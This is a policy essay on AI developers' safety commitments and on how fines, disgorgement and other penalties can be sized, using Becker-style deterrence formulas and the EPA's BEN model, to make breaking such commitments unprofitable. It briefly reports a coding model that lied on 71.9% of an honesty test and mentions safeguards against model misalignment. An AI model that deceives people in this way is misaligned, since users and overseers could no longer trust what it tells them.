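# Contracts and penalties that make it unprofitable for AI developers to break safety commitments

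## Safety commitments and what a developer gains by breaking them

Companies that build artificial intelligence make promises about safety. They promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, to guard it against theft, to report what they find, and sometimes to hold a model back until they can make it safe. A safety commitment is any stated obligation of this sort, whether the company took it on freely, agreed to it in a contract or owes it under a statute. Most such commitments come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. (Statutes draw the line by the computing power that goes into training, and often by revenue as well.)

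Keeping safety commitments takes money and time. Tests need staff and computing power, security needs equipment, and a model earns nothing while its release is delayed for either. A company can therefore profit by breaking a commitment. Fines, contract clauses, forfeited deposits and orders to hand over profits can remove that gain, leaving the company no richer than if it had kept the commitment. These measures work only if someone has the power to enforce the commitment and the company's gain can be roughly estimated.

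### Who can enforce a commitment

Most AI safety commitments began as voluntary pledges, which are not in themselves enforceable in court. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of pledges to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws), sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a bridge to government action but gave less detail on what would happen to a company that broke one. When the first seven signed, Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact outline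 for how the White House could hold them to account.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, documents that set out levels of risk and the precautions each level triggers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how these frameworks have fared, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to company safety policies and violations of them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company writes its own rules and judges its own performance against them.

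If a developer makes a safety promise in a contract, the other party can sue when the developer breaks it. Suppose a group of hospitals buys access to a model, and the developer promises in the contract that an outside laboratory will test every new version before the hospitals receive it. If the developer ships an untested version, the hospitals can go to court. A member of the public who fears the same model usually cannot, because courts generally let only the parties to a contract enforce it. A signature alone does not make an agreement a contract. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements on research, testing and evaluation between a US government testing body and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether a court would enforce such an agreement depends on whether its terms are definite enough to apply and show an intention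 to create legal obligations.

When a statute imposes the duty, a public authority can act even if no customer complains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. A voluntary safety document can therefore gain legal force, but only if the company uses it to meet these obligations. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and did not include its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them.

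### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent pledge is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt. The company monitors its models in training and in use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems, an independent external auditor also assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees both.

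Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a court can only enforce a legal duty, and the Accord creates none. Congress did not enact it. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* points out that it contains no new offence or financial penalty and gives the government no power to fine a company or block a model. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, says it carries no legal weight. Even if the Accord were legally binding, some of its terms would be too vague for a judge to apply easily. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* requires "robust" controls, but the signatories define "robust" through their own "standards and best practices". They add that it may make sense to turn the steps into law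 over time.

The terms have since become somewhat firmer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company that misses the deadline still owes no penalty or compensation.

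In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California says the Accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. The Accord could be enforced indirectly through the US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that tells the public it has an auditor when it has none may break that law, even though it was free not to hire one. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law covers false statements, so it does not reach a company that admits it has fallen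 short.

### How far companies kept the 2023 pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt from the pledges. They cover, for example, external red-teaming and programmes to detect insider threats. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They scored an indicator 1 if they found documents sufficient to show that the company had done what it describes, and 0 if they did not. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish.

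The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Security of model weights was by far the weakest area. The average across its three indicators was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A 0 means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so these figures are not a breach rate. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. A developer may have excellent security and good reasons to keep the details from thieves. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so a pledge to guard model weights fits them poorly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to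 tell the public about it. They recommend commitments that specify what evidence would count as completion, and reports that outsiders can verify. A penalty would need both, because it would be unfair to punish a company only for a lack of public evidence.

### Breach and open revision

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment still in force. In one of the clearest alleged cases, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

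In other cases, the developer and its critics disagree about what a commitment requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity. No independent body existed to settle the question before the model was released.

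A company can also change the commitment itself. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy provides an example of both a trivial breach and a revision. The policy called for evaluations every three months, but the latest round had finished three days late, according to the version log on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing.

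The revision that drew the most attention came on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions of the policy had tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

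Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for higher levels also looked impossible for one company alone. The think tank RAND, for example, describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic's underlying argument was about collective action. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had stopped.

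Critics found this hard to reconcile with what they had understood Anthropic to promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that many people took the pause pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. However, the pledge had always been weaker than it sounded. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed it to do so if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but acknowledges that it had been easy to think otherwise.

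There is also a case for how Anthropic did this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks that breaking them officially now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to a more favourable view, partly because existing safeguards stay in place and partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Those reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

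The rewrite was not a breach under the definition above. Anthropic announced it, the policy had always allowed revision, and the company had not yet reached the levels at which the hardest safeguards would have been required. But revising a costly promise saves a developer much the same expense as breaking it, without incurring a penalty for breach. Gallagher regards this as a failure that current laws cannot address.

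### Four kinds of gain

The gain from breach, G, is what the developer earns by breaching minus what it would have earned by complying. The second amount is subtracted because a developer that releases a model too early would usually have earned something by releasing it a little later. G can include four kinds of gain. The sums in the examples below are invented.

Costs avoided are expenses that the developer never pays. Suppose a developer promises that before it releases each model, outside specialists will test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, at a cost of $3 million. If it skips the test and replaces the model a year later, nobody will go back and test the old one, so the developer keeps the $3 million permanently.

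A developer that delays the cost of a safety commitment still pays it eventually, but has the use of the money in the meantime. For example, a developer might promise to spend $20 million on better protection for model weights before launch. If it installs the protection a year late and could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, the delay is worth about $2 million to it.

When a commitment requires a developer to finish an evaluation before a release, the developer can bring revenue forward by releasing early. The Midas Project's complaint against Google gives a possible example. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February 2026, the company shipped an update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google maintained that the older model's evaluations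 applied and that additional ones had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had been running on the new model. If she is right, Google had the new model on the market seven days early. The gain from releasing a week early is the value of receiving income sooner, plus any sales the developer would not otherwise have made.

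A lead over rivals is the hardest gain to measure and may well be the largest. A developer that breaks a promise to pause, for example, can sign up customers who then build their own software around its model and are slow to leave, and it can use the model to help develop the next one. These advantages may last long after the pause would have ended. Nobody has measured them, and the evidence for their size comes mostly from what people at the companies say about the pressure they feel. Karnofsky wrote of enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the capabilities that would trigger costly safeguards, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht,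 argued in July 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns.

The temptation to break a commitment therefore varies a good deal between commitments. Anthropic reports that it could introduce its current tier of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It did so, but it gave up its open-ended promise to stop.

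### What a court or regulator can order

The law has four basic responses to a broken obligation, and the hospitals' contract can illustrate all of them. The developer promised an outside test but skipped it, which saved $3 million. It then delivered the model, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

Compensation, which lawyers call damages, is money the wrongdoer pays the victim, and a court measures it by the victim's loss. In contract cases, the aim is to put the victim in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. The hospitals might argue that an untested model is worth less than a tested one. If they cannot prove that, they have lost little or nothing, and the developer keeps nearly all of its $3 million. Safety commitments are especially prone to this problem because many breaches raise the chance of a disaster without causing any harm that a particular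 person can show.

A fine requires a statute and goes to the state, so the hospitals could not collect one. A regulator might, if the law also required the test. Legislators may set fines by the seriousness of the conduct, by the company's revenue or at a flat maximum, so a fine need not match the victim's loss or the wrongdoer's gain. If the maximum were $1 million, as it is for a single violation of SB 53, the developer in the example would still be $2 million ahead after paying it.

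Disgorgement is a court order to hand over the profit made from a wrong, whatever the victim's loss. Here, the developer would have to give up the $3 million even if the hospitals could not show any loss. Courts do not grant this remedy for every breach of contract. The profit is also much easier to calculate when it is an avoided testing bill than when it is a lead over rivals.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. For example, the court might tell the developer to withdraw the model from the hospitals until the laboratory has tested it. The judge doesn't have to calculate a loss or a gain, because an injunction doesn't set a sum to be paid. It stops further profit from the day it takes effect, but the developer keeps what it earned before then unless the court also awards money.

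## How large a penalty must be to make breach unprofitable

Courts and regulators may not penalize every broken commitment. If they take back only the developer's gain when they do, breaking commitments remains profitable on average. The penalty must therefore exceed the gain by enough to offset the breaches that go unpunished.

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out how large a penalty must be to make breaking the law unprofitable. He assumed that people break the law if they expect to end up better off than they would by spending their time and money on something else. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery, and it applies in much the same way to a company deciding whether to keep a promise.

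### The break-even penalty

The calculation needs three quantities. G is the gain from breach. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers the breach, proves it and obtains a sanction. F is the total that the developer then pays, including any fine, compensation and surrendered profit. Assume for now that the developer is risk-neutral, which means that it treats a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000 as equal to a certain payment of $100. On average, a breach then earns it:

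G − p × F

Breach does not pay if p × F is at least as large as G. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest total payment that removes the gain:

F ≥ G / p

Economists call 1/p the multiplier because a court must multiply the gain, G, by it. The developer breaks even if the payment is exactly G/p, so the payment must be slightly larger to make compliance the better choice.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a new model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer releases the model without waiting and gains $600 million. About half of such breaches are discovered, and regulators prove and punish half of those, so the probability of punishment, p, is 25%.

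If the only sanction is disgorgement, the developer hands over its $600 million gain in one case out of four and keeps it in the other three. The expected penalty is $150 million, which leaves an expected profit of $450 million, or (1 − p) × G. To remove this profit, the total payment must reach $600 million divided by 0.25, which is $2.4 billion. The developer would then lose a net $1.8 billion in one case out of four and gain $600 million in the other three, so its expected profit would be zero. Disgorgement covers the first $600 million, and a fine or another sanction has to cover the other $1.8 billion.

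The required sum rises steeply as detection becomes less likely:

| Chance of a sanction (p) | Expected profit if the developer only surrenders its gain | Break-even total payment | Part of the payment beyond the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $600 million | $0 |
| 50% | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| 25% | $450 million | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 10% | $540 million | $6 billion | $5.4 billion |
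| 5% | $570 million | $12 billion | $11.4 billion |

A larger penalty may not make up for a lower chance of punishment. A risk-neutral company responds only to p × F, so in theory a government could save money by dismissing most of its inspectors, letting p fall to 1% and raising the penalty to $60 billion. Becker showed that this would be the cheapest policy if all offenders were risk-neutral and nothing else changed. But he also pointed out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. In the example, if doubling the penalty to $4.8 billion made courts so reluctant that p fell from 25% to 10%, the expected penalty would drop from $600 million to $480 million, and breach would be profitable again. A company's wealth also limits deterrence, since a developer that has only $5 billion would lose no more from a $60 billion fine than from a $5 billion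 one.

### Payment years after the breach

So far the developer has paid the penalty at the same time as it gained from the breach. But investigations, trials and appeals can take years, and the developer has the use of the money in the meantime. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observes that a professional criminal compares the present values of the returns and costs of crime. The present value of a future payment is the amount someone would have to invest today to have the full sum when it falls due.

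If the developer pays t years after it gains, and can earn a return of r a year on its money, the present value of the penalty is F / (1 + r)^t. The condition becomes:

F ≥ G × (1 + r)^t / p

If payment is delayed by four years and the developer earns 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the break-even payment in the example rises from $2.4 billion to about $3.5 billion. If the penalty stayed at $2.4 billion, the breach would be worth about $190 million to the developer on average. A fast-growing AI company might expect to earn much more than 10% by investing the money in its next model. At 25% a year, the break-even payment is about $5.9 billion.

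A court can cancel the effect of delay by charging interest from the day of the gain at the developer's own rate of return. If it charges 5% a year while the developer earns 10%, the penalty before interest must still rise to about $2.9 billion.

### Which breaches to prevent

A penalty of G/p removes the profit from every breach, including any that would do more good than harm. Suppose a developer has promised thirty days of outside testing before each update, then learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model already in use. It has a repaired version ready. Waiting thirty days would cost users $50 million, while releasing the repair untested creates an expected harm of only $5 million, so people are better off if the developer breaks its promise.

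A penalty based on harm would allow the developer to release the repair. If H is the expected harm and the penalty is H/p, the expected penalty equals H, and the developer will commit the breach only if its gain is larger than the harm. Here the penalty would be $20 million and the expected penalty $5 million, so the developer would release the repair if that were worth more than $5 million to it. Becker adds that offenders should cover the cost of catching and convicting them. Contract lawyers defend some broken promises with a similar argument, called efficient breach. A simpler solution here would be to write an exception for urgent repairs into the commitment.

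For other commitments, the aim should be to prevent every breach. Becker shows that if every offence does more harm than the offender gains, and enforcement costs nothing, the best policy is to set penalties high enough to stop all offences. A promise to guard the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is probably one of these commitments. Nobody can recall stolen weights once copies have spread, and the possible damage is far greater than the cost of guarding them. Because enforcement costs money, some breaches will still happen, but a developer should never be able to justify one by offering to pay for it.

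Becker and Stigler disagree about whether an offender's gain, in this case the developer's, should count as a benefit to society. Becker counts it. Stigler doubts that society places any positive value on what an offender gets from murder, rape or arson, and thinks the cases in which it does value an offender's gain are few and small.

Whether to base an AI developer's penalty on the harm from a breach or on the developer's gain depends on where the gain comes from. An early release may benefit customers by giving them something useful sooner. But suppose a developer gains $600 million by breaking its commitment and releasing early, and $450 million of that is profit on customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good model from a rival that finished its tests. The rival loses that $450 million, so only $150 million of the gain is new. If the expected harm to the public is $300 million,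 the breach does more harm than good. However, an expected penalty of $300 million would leave the developer $300 million ahead. A harm-based penalty would deter the breach only if the authority also counted the rival's loss, which brings the total harm to $750 million. There is therefore a good case for removing the whole gain when much of it comes from a lead over rivals.

### Mistakes about the gain and the harm

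When a breach causes more harm than the developer gains from it, an accurate penalty based on either the harm or the gain will prevent it. Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that penalties based on gain are much more likely to fail when the court makes mistakes. If an act earns someone $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, a $950 penalty leaves a profit of $50, so the person will commit the act whether it does $2,000 or $200,000 of harm. If the penalty is based on harm instead, a court can underestimate $200,000 of harm by a very large margin and still charge more than $1,000.

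Underestimating the gain also makes breach profitable when a court applies the multiplier. If the court estimates the $600 million gain at $570 million, an error of 5%, it will set the penalty at $2.28 billion, and the breach will be worth $30 million on average.

Polinsky and Shavell compare gain-based and harm-based penalties in an imaginary population of one million people who can each commit a harmful act. The gains and harms range independently from $1 to $100. The court punishes people only when it believes the harm was greater than the gain, and people know in advance what mistakes the court will make. With perfect information, total gains minus total harms come to $16.665 million. Mistakes of at most $1 about both the gain and the harm reduce this by 32% if penalties are based on gain, but by less than 1% if they are based on harm. When mistakes about harm can be as large as $25,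 the reduction is 35% for gain-based penalties and 4% for harm-based ones.

These figures assume a penalty exactly equal to the estimated gain, which leaves no room for error. More generally, when a court can misjudge both the gain and the harm, and offenders can foresee its mistakes, either gain-based or harm-based penalties may work better, although harm-based penalties do better if the mistakes about harm are small enough.

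Safety breaches by AI developers are hard to deter with penalties based on either the developer's gain or the harm caused. Most skipped tests will never lead to a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell consider an act that earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If courts act only after harm occurs, a penalty equal to the gain costs the offender $50 on average, so the act is still profitable. A penalty equal to the harm costs $250 on average, which deters the act. This favours harm-based penalties, but only if the offender can pay them, and an AI disaster could cost more than any developer owns. A court that acted before a disaster would have to estimate the probability and size of an event that may have no precedent, and its errors could easily be large.

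The gain is sometimes easier to calculate, as when a developer avoids the cost of testing. Polinsky and Shavell suggest making gain-based penalties more robust by charging the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely underestimates. If a regulator thinks its estimates may be up to 20% too low, it can divide them by 0.8 before applying the multiplier. An estimate of $480 million then produces a penalty of $2.4 billion, which is enough to deter a developer whose true gain is $600 million. If the regulator correctly estimates the gain at $600 million, the developer pays $3 billion. The regulator needs both the margin, to cover underestimates, and the multiplier, to account for the chance that a breach goes unpunished. The US racketeering statute, for example, allows fines of up to twice the offender's gross profits. If those profits were $600 million, the maximum fine would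 be $1.2 billion, and a developer with a 25% chance of being punished would still expect to make $300 million.

### Forbidding a breach or putting a price on it

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, calls a payment a price if it is charged for something the law permits and a sanction if it punishes something the law forbids. The same sum can be either, but the difference affects how companies behave when the sum is set too high or too low.

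In the example of the promised thirty days of testing, suppose that each skipped day creates an expected harm of $10 million. A price equal to that harm would charge the developer $10 million for each day it skips. A developer that would earn $15 million a day by releasing early will pay and release, while one that would earn $6 million a day will finish the tests. A price is useful when the cost of waiting varies widely between companies and the authority does not know each company's cost. But the authority must know the harm, because if it sets the price at only $5 million, the second developer will also release early.

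Under a sanction, the developer pays nothing if it completes thirty days of testing and a large sum if it falls short. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short teaching summary of Cooter's article, describes this as a sudden jump in cost when someone enters the forbidden zone. Because of the jump, the exact size of the penalty matters less. Once the penalty is high enough to make compliance cheaper than breach, raising it from $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion doesn't change what the developer does. But the authority must get the standard right, because if ten days of testing would have been enough, a thirty-day requirement makes every developer waste twenty.

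A sanction suits most serious safety commitments better than a price, because regulators and outside experts usually know more about which tests a developer should run than about the dollar value of the harm from skipping them. Living Economics suggests that most people will obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, and some developers may do so too. But a developer can also treat a sanction as a price by multiplying it by the chance of getting caught, as in Becker's calculation. For that developer, any payment below G/p is in effect a fee for permission to break the rule.

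### Courts that punish the innocent

Large penalties also create risk for companies that keep their promises. Suppose a developer that has complied faces a 2% chance that a court will wrongly find a breach. With a penalty of $2.4 billion, its expected loss is $48 million. It might respond by running unnecessary tests or delaying safe models. If the commitment is voluntary, promising less would be even easier.

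Wrongful penalties also make breach more attractive, because a company that complies no longer escapes punishment entirely. Stigler makes this point about convicting innocent people. If q is the chance of a wrongful penalty, complying lowers the developer's risk only from p to q, and the condition becomes:

F ≥ G / (p − q)

In the example, the break-even penalty rises from $2.4 billion to about $2.6 billion, which in turn makes mistakes more expensive for compliant companies.

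The best remedy is to write obligations so clearly that courts rarely make mistakes. Legislators can also require stronger proof, but then more guilty developers will escape penalties. If stronger proof cut q to 0.5% and p to 20%, the break-even penalty would rise to about $3.1 billion, but a compliant developer's expected cost would fall to about $15 million. Stronger proof would therefore protect compliant developers in this case, as long as the law allowed the larger penalty. A developer could still decline to make a voluntary promise, which is a strong argument for imposing the most important duties by statute.

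### The same penalty for every breach

If small and serious breaches carry the same penalty, a developer that has already committed a small breach has no further penalty to deter it from a serious one. Stigler calls this missing incentive marginal deterrence. If a thief would lose his hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. The expected penalty should therefore rise with the expected gain, so that each step towards a more serious breach costs the developer more than it earns.

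A single fixed penalty has a similar weakness when a company breaks the same commitment repeatedly. If the developer in the example skips the tests for four models, it gains $2.4 billion in total. The chance that regulators catch it at least once is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. If they can charge it only one $2.4 billion penalty for all four breaches, the expected penalty is about $1.64 billion, which leaves the developer with an expected profit of about $760 million. A separate penalty for each breach removes this profit, but only if regulators have the same chance of proving each one.

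Concealment needs its own penalty. If the developer can reduce p from 25% to 10% by hiding the evidence, it lowers its expected penalty by $360 million, and the total penalty for a concealed breach has to be $6 billion to cancel that advantage. Rewarding confession also makes sense. A developer that has skipped the tests and says nothing faces an expected penalty of $600 million. If it can settle by reporting itself and paying slightly less than that, it has a reason to come forward, and the breach still earns it almost nothing.

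### Penalties out of proportion to the wrong

A payment of $2.4 billion may look unfair when the developer gained a quarter of that and nobody was hurt. The multiplier seems to make one company pay for breaches that other companies got away with. Its defenders can reply that every company faces the same odds of being caught when it decides whether to breach, and can avoid the penalty by keeping its promise. That reply is weaker if the obligation was unclear or the breach was accidental, because the developer then didn't choose to risk the penalty.

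The US Constitution also limits penalties by forbidding excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a man who had tried to leave the country without declaring $357,144 in cash. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the Court held that this would be grossly disproportional to the offence, partly because the money was lawfully his and the failure to report it had done little harm. A developer that failed to file a safety report could also argue that the failure did little harm, although its case would be harder to make if it had gained $600 million from the failure.

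Better detection makes large multipliers unnecessary. If p rose from 25% to 75%, the break-even payment would fall to $800 million, only $200 million more than the gain. Inspections and audits cost money, but they may be the only option if courts will not approve the larger payment.

### Managers who see the risk differently

The true probability of punishment, p, affects a developer's behaviour only if its managers know it. If they believe the probability is 10%, they will treat a $2.4 billion penalty as an expected loss of $240 million and break the commitment. Regulators can correct this underestimate by publicising the cases they win, or compensate for it by raising the penalty to $6 billion.

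Managers may also not be risk-neutral. A 25% chance of paying $2.4 billion and a 50% chance of paying $1.2 billion have the same expected cost, but the second will do more to deter a founder who likes risk. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size, and that people who dislike risk do the opposite. He cites early studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery, burglary and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Executives may well differ from people who commit these crimes, so this is only weak evidence that AI companies would respond the same way.

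Becker says that his approach does not require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. That is a fair defence of his general prediction that higher or more likely penalties will reduce offences, but not of the exact $2.4 billion figure, which depends on how the developer's managers estimate and weigh the risk.

A company's managers may have different interests from the company. An executive who receives a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and leaves before the investigation ends, can profit from a breach that costs the company billions. A larger fine on the company will not deter that executive unless the company or a court can take back the bonus.

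## Measuring the gain from a breach

To estimate G, a regulator needs to know what the developer earned after the breach and what it would have earned by complying. The developer's accounts show only its actual earnings. Someone has to reconstruct the alternative, which economists call the counterfactual, because it never happened.

The measured gain depends heavily on the alternative used for comparison. Suppose a developer earns $300 million from a new model in the six weeks after releasing it too early. If its older model would have earned $180 million in those weeks, the breach gained it $120 million. Comparing the $300 million with no sales at all would overstate the gain, and comparing it with an optimistic sales forecast of $320 million would suggest no gain.

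### How the EPA calculates the benefit of breaking pollution rules

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made this kind of comparison since 1984. Its policy, described in a notice on its methods (EPA 2005), is that a civil penalty should at least recover what the violator gained. The agency adds a sum for the seriousness of the violation, so that the violator ends up worse off than companies that complied.

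One commenter proposed charging violators either their gain or the cost of the environmental damage, whichever was smaller. EPA rejected this because a company could then profit from any violation that caused little measurable damage. It also thought the proposal was unfair to companies that had obeyed the law, and said that environmental damage is extremely hard to put a dollar value on. It believed that agencies should weigh costs to society when they write a rule, rather than when they set a penalty.

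EPA recognises three sources of gain: delayed costs, avoided costs and what it calls illegal competitive advantage. Its computer program BEN calculates the first two. For example, a factory that installs a required filter two years late delays the cost of the filter and avoids two years of labour, energy and maintenance costs.

BEN starts with an estimate of what compliance costs. It adjusts this for inflation to produce two schedules of payments, one for a company that complied on time and one for what the violator actually did. It then subtracts the tax that each payment saves, since companies can deduct compliance costs from their taxable income. (They can almost never deduct civil penalties.) Next, it discounts both schedules to the date when the violation began and takes the difference. Finally, it adds a return on that difference up to the day the violator pays the penalty:

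B = (present value of on-time costs − present value of actual costs) × (1 + r)^T

Here B is the benefit, r is the yearly rate of return and T is the number of years between the start of the violation and the payment.

Suppose the filter costs $1 million and takes $200,000 a year to run. The factory installs it two years late and pays the penalty a year after that. After tax at 25%, the filter costs $750,000 and running it costs $150,000 a year. At a 10% return, delaying the purchase was worth about $130,000 when the violation began, and avoiding the running costs was worth about $260,000. With three years' return added, the total gain is about $520,000 by the time the factory pays the penalty. This example leaves out inflation and later replacements, and it treats the filter's whole cost as deductible at once, whereas BEN spreads the deduction over several years.

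The result depends heavily on the rate of return. At 25%, the benefit in the example would be about $950,000. Some of BEN's other standard settings are designed to produce low figures. For example, the program assumes that a company pays the highest tax rate, which lowers the estimated cost of compliance and therefore the estimated saving from a violation.

BEN is easy to use. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists the information BEN needs: the dates of violation, compliance and payment, the cost of complying, and the year of the cost estimate. EPA uses the program mainly to negotiate settlements. In court, it relies on a financial expert instead, because the other side can't cross-examine a program.

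EPA's BEN program is simple because it assumes that the violator would have earned the same revenue if it had complied. That is reasonable for a factory that sells the same goods with or without a filter, but not for a company that sells a banned pesticide, since it would have had no such sales if it had obeyed the law. EPA calls the extra gain in these cases an illegal competitive advantage and calculates it case by case. When EPA asked whether a program could do this, the broad consensus was that none could. Its Science Advisory Board studied the problem and published an advisory in September 2005, according to EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models*. Training slides from NEWMOA, an association of state waste officials in the north-eastern United States, still place such profits outside BEN (*EcBen and BEN Model 2021*, 2022).

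### A model released six weeks early

Suppose an AI developer must let an outside laboratory spend six weeks testing whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks. The test costs $4 million. The developer skips it and releases the model at once.

The new model brings in $80 million a week and costs $30 million a week to run, which leaves $50 million. The older model would have made $30 million a week after its running costs, so the early release adds $20 million a week, or $120 million over six weeks if the next model replaces this one on the same date either way.

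Only part of the $120 million is gain. Some customers have a single job for the model, such as translating an archive, and would still have paid for it six weeks later. If $40 million comes from them, the developer gains only six weeks' return on that money. The other $80 million comes from everyday use. Customers without access to the model in March would not make up for it by buying more in May, so the developer would have lost these sales by waiting.

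With tax at 25% and a return of 10% a year, the gain is:

| Source of gain | Before tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|
| Test the developer never paid for | $4 million | $3 million |
| Profit on sales it would have lost by waiting | $80 million | $60 million |
| Return on $40 million received six weeks early | $0.4 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $84.4 million | $63.3 million |

BEN would count only the $3 million, less than 5% of the total, because it holds revenue constant. A developer that makes losses and pays no tax would gain close to the full $84.4 million.

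If the developer pays the penalty three years later, the gain will have grown from $63.3 million to about $84 million. With a 25% chance of punishment, the break-even penalty is about $337 million. This figure already allows for the delay, so a court that added interest from the day of the breach would count the delay twice.

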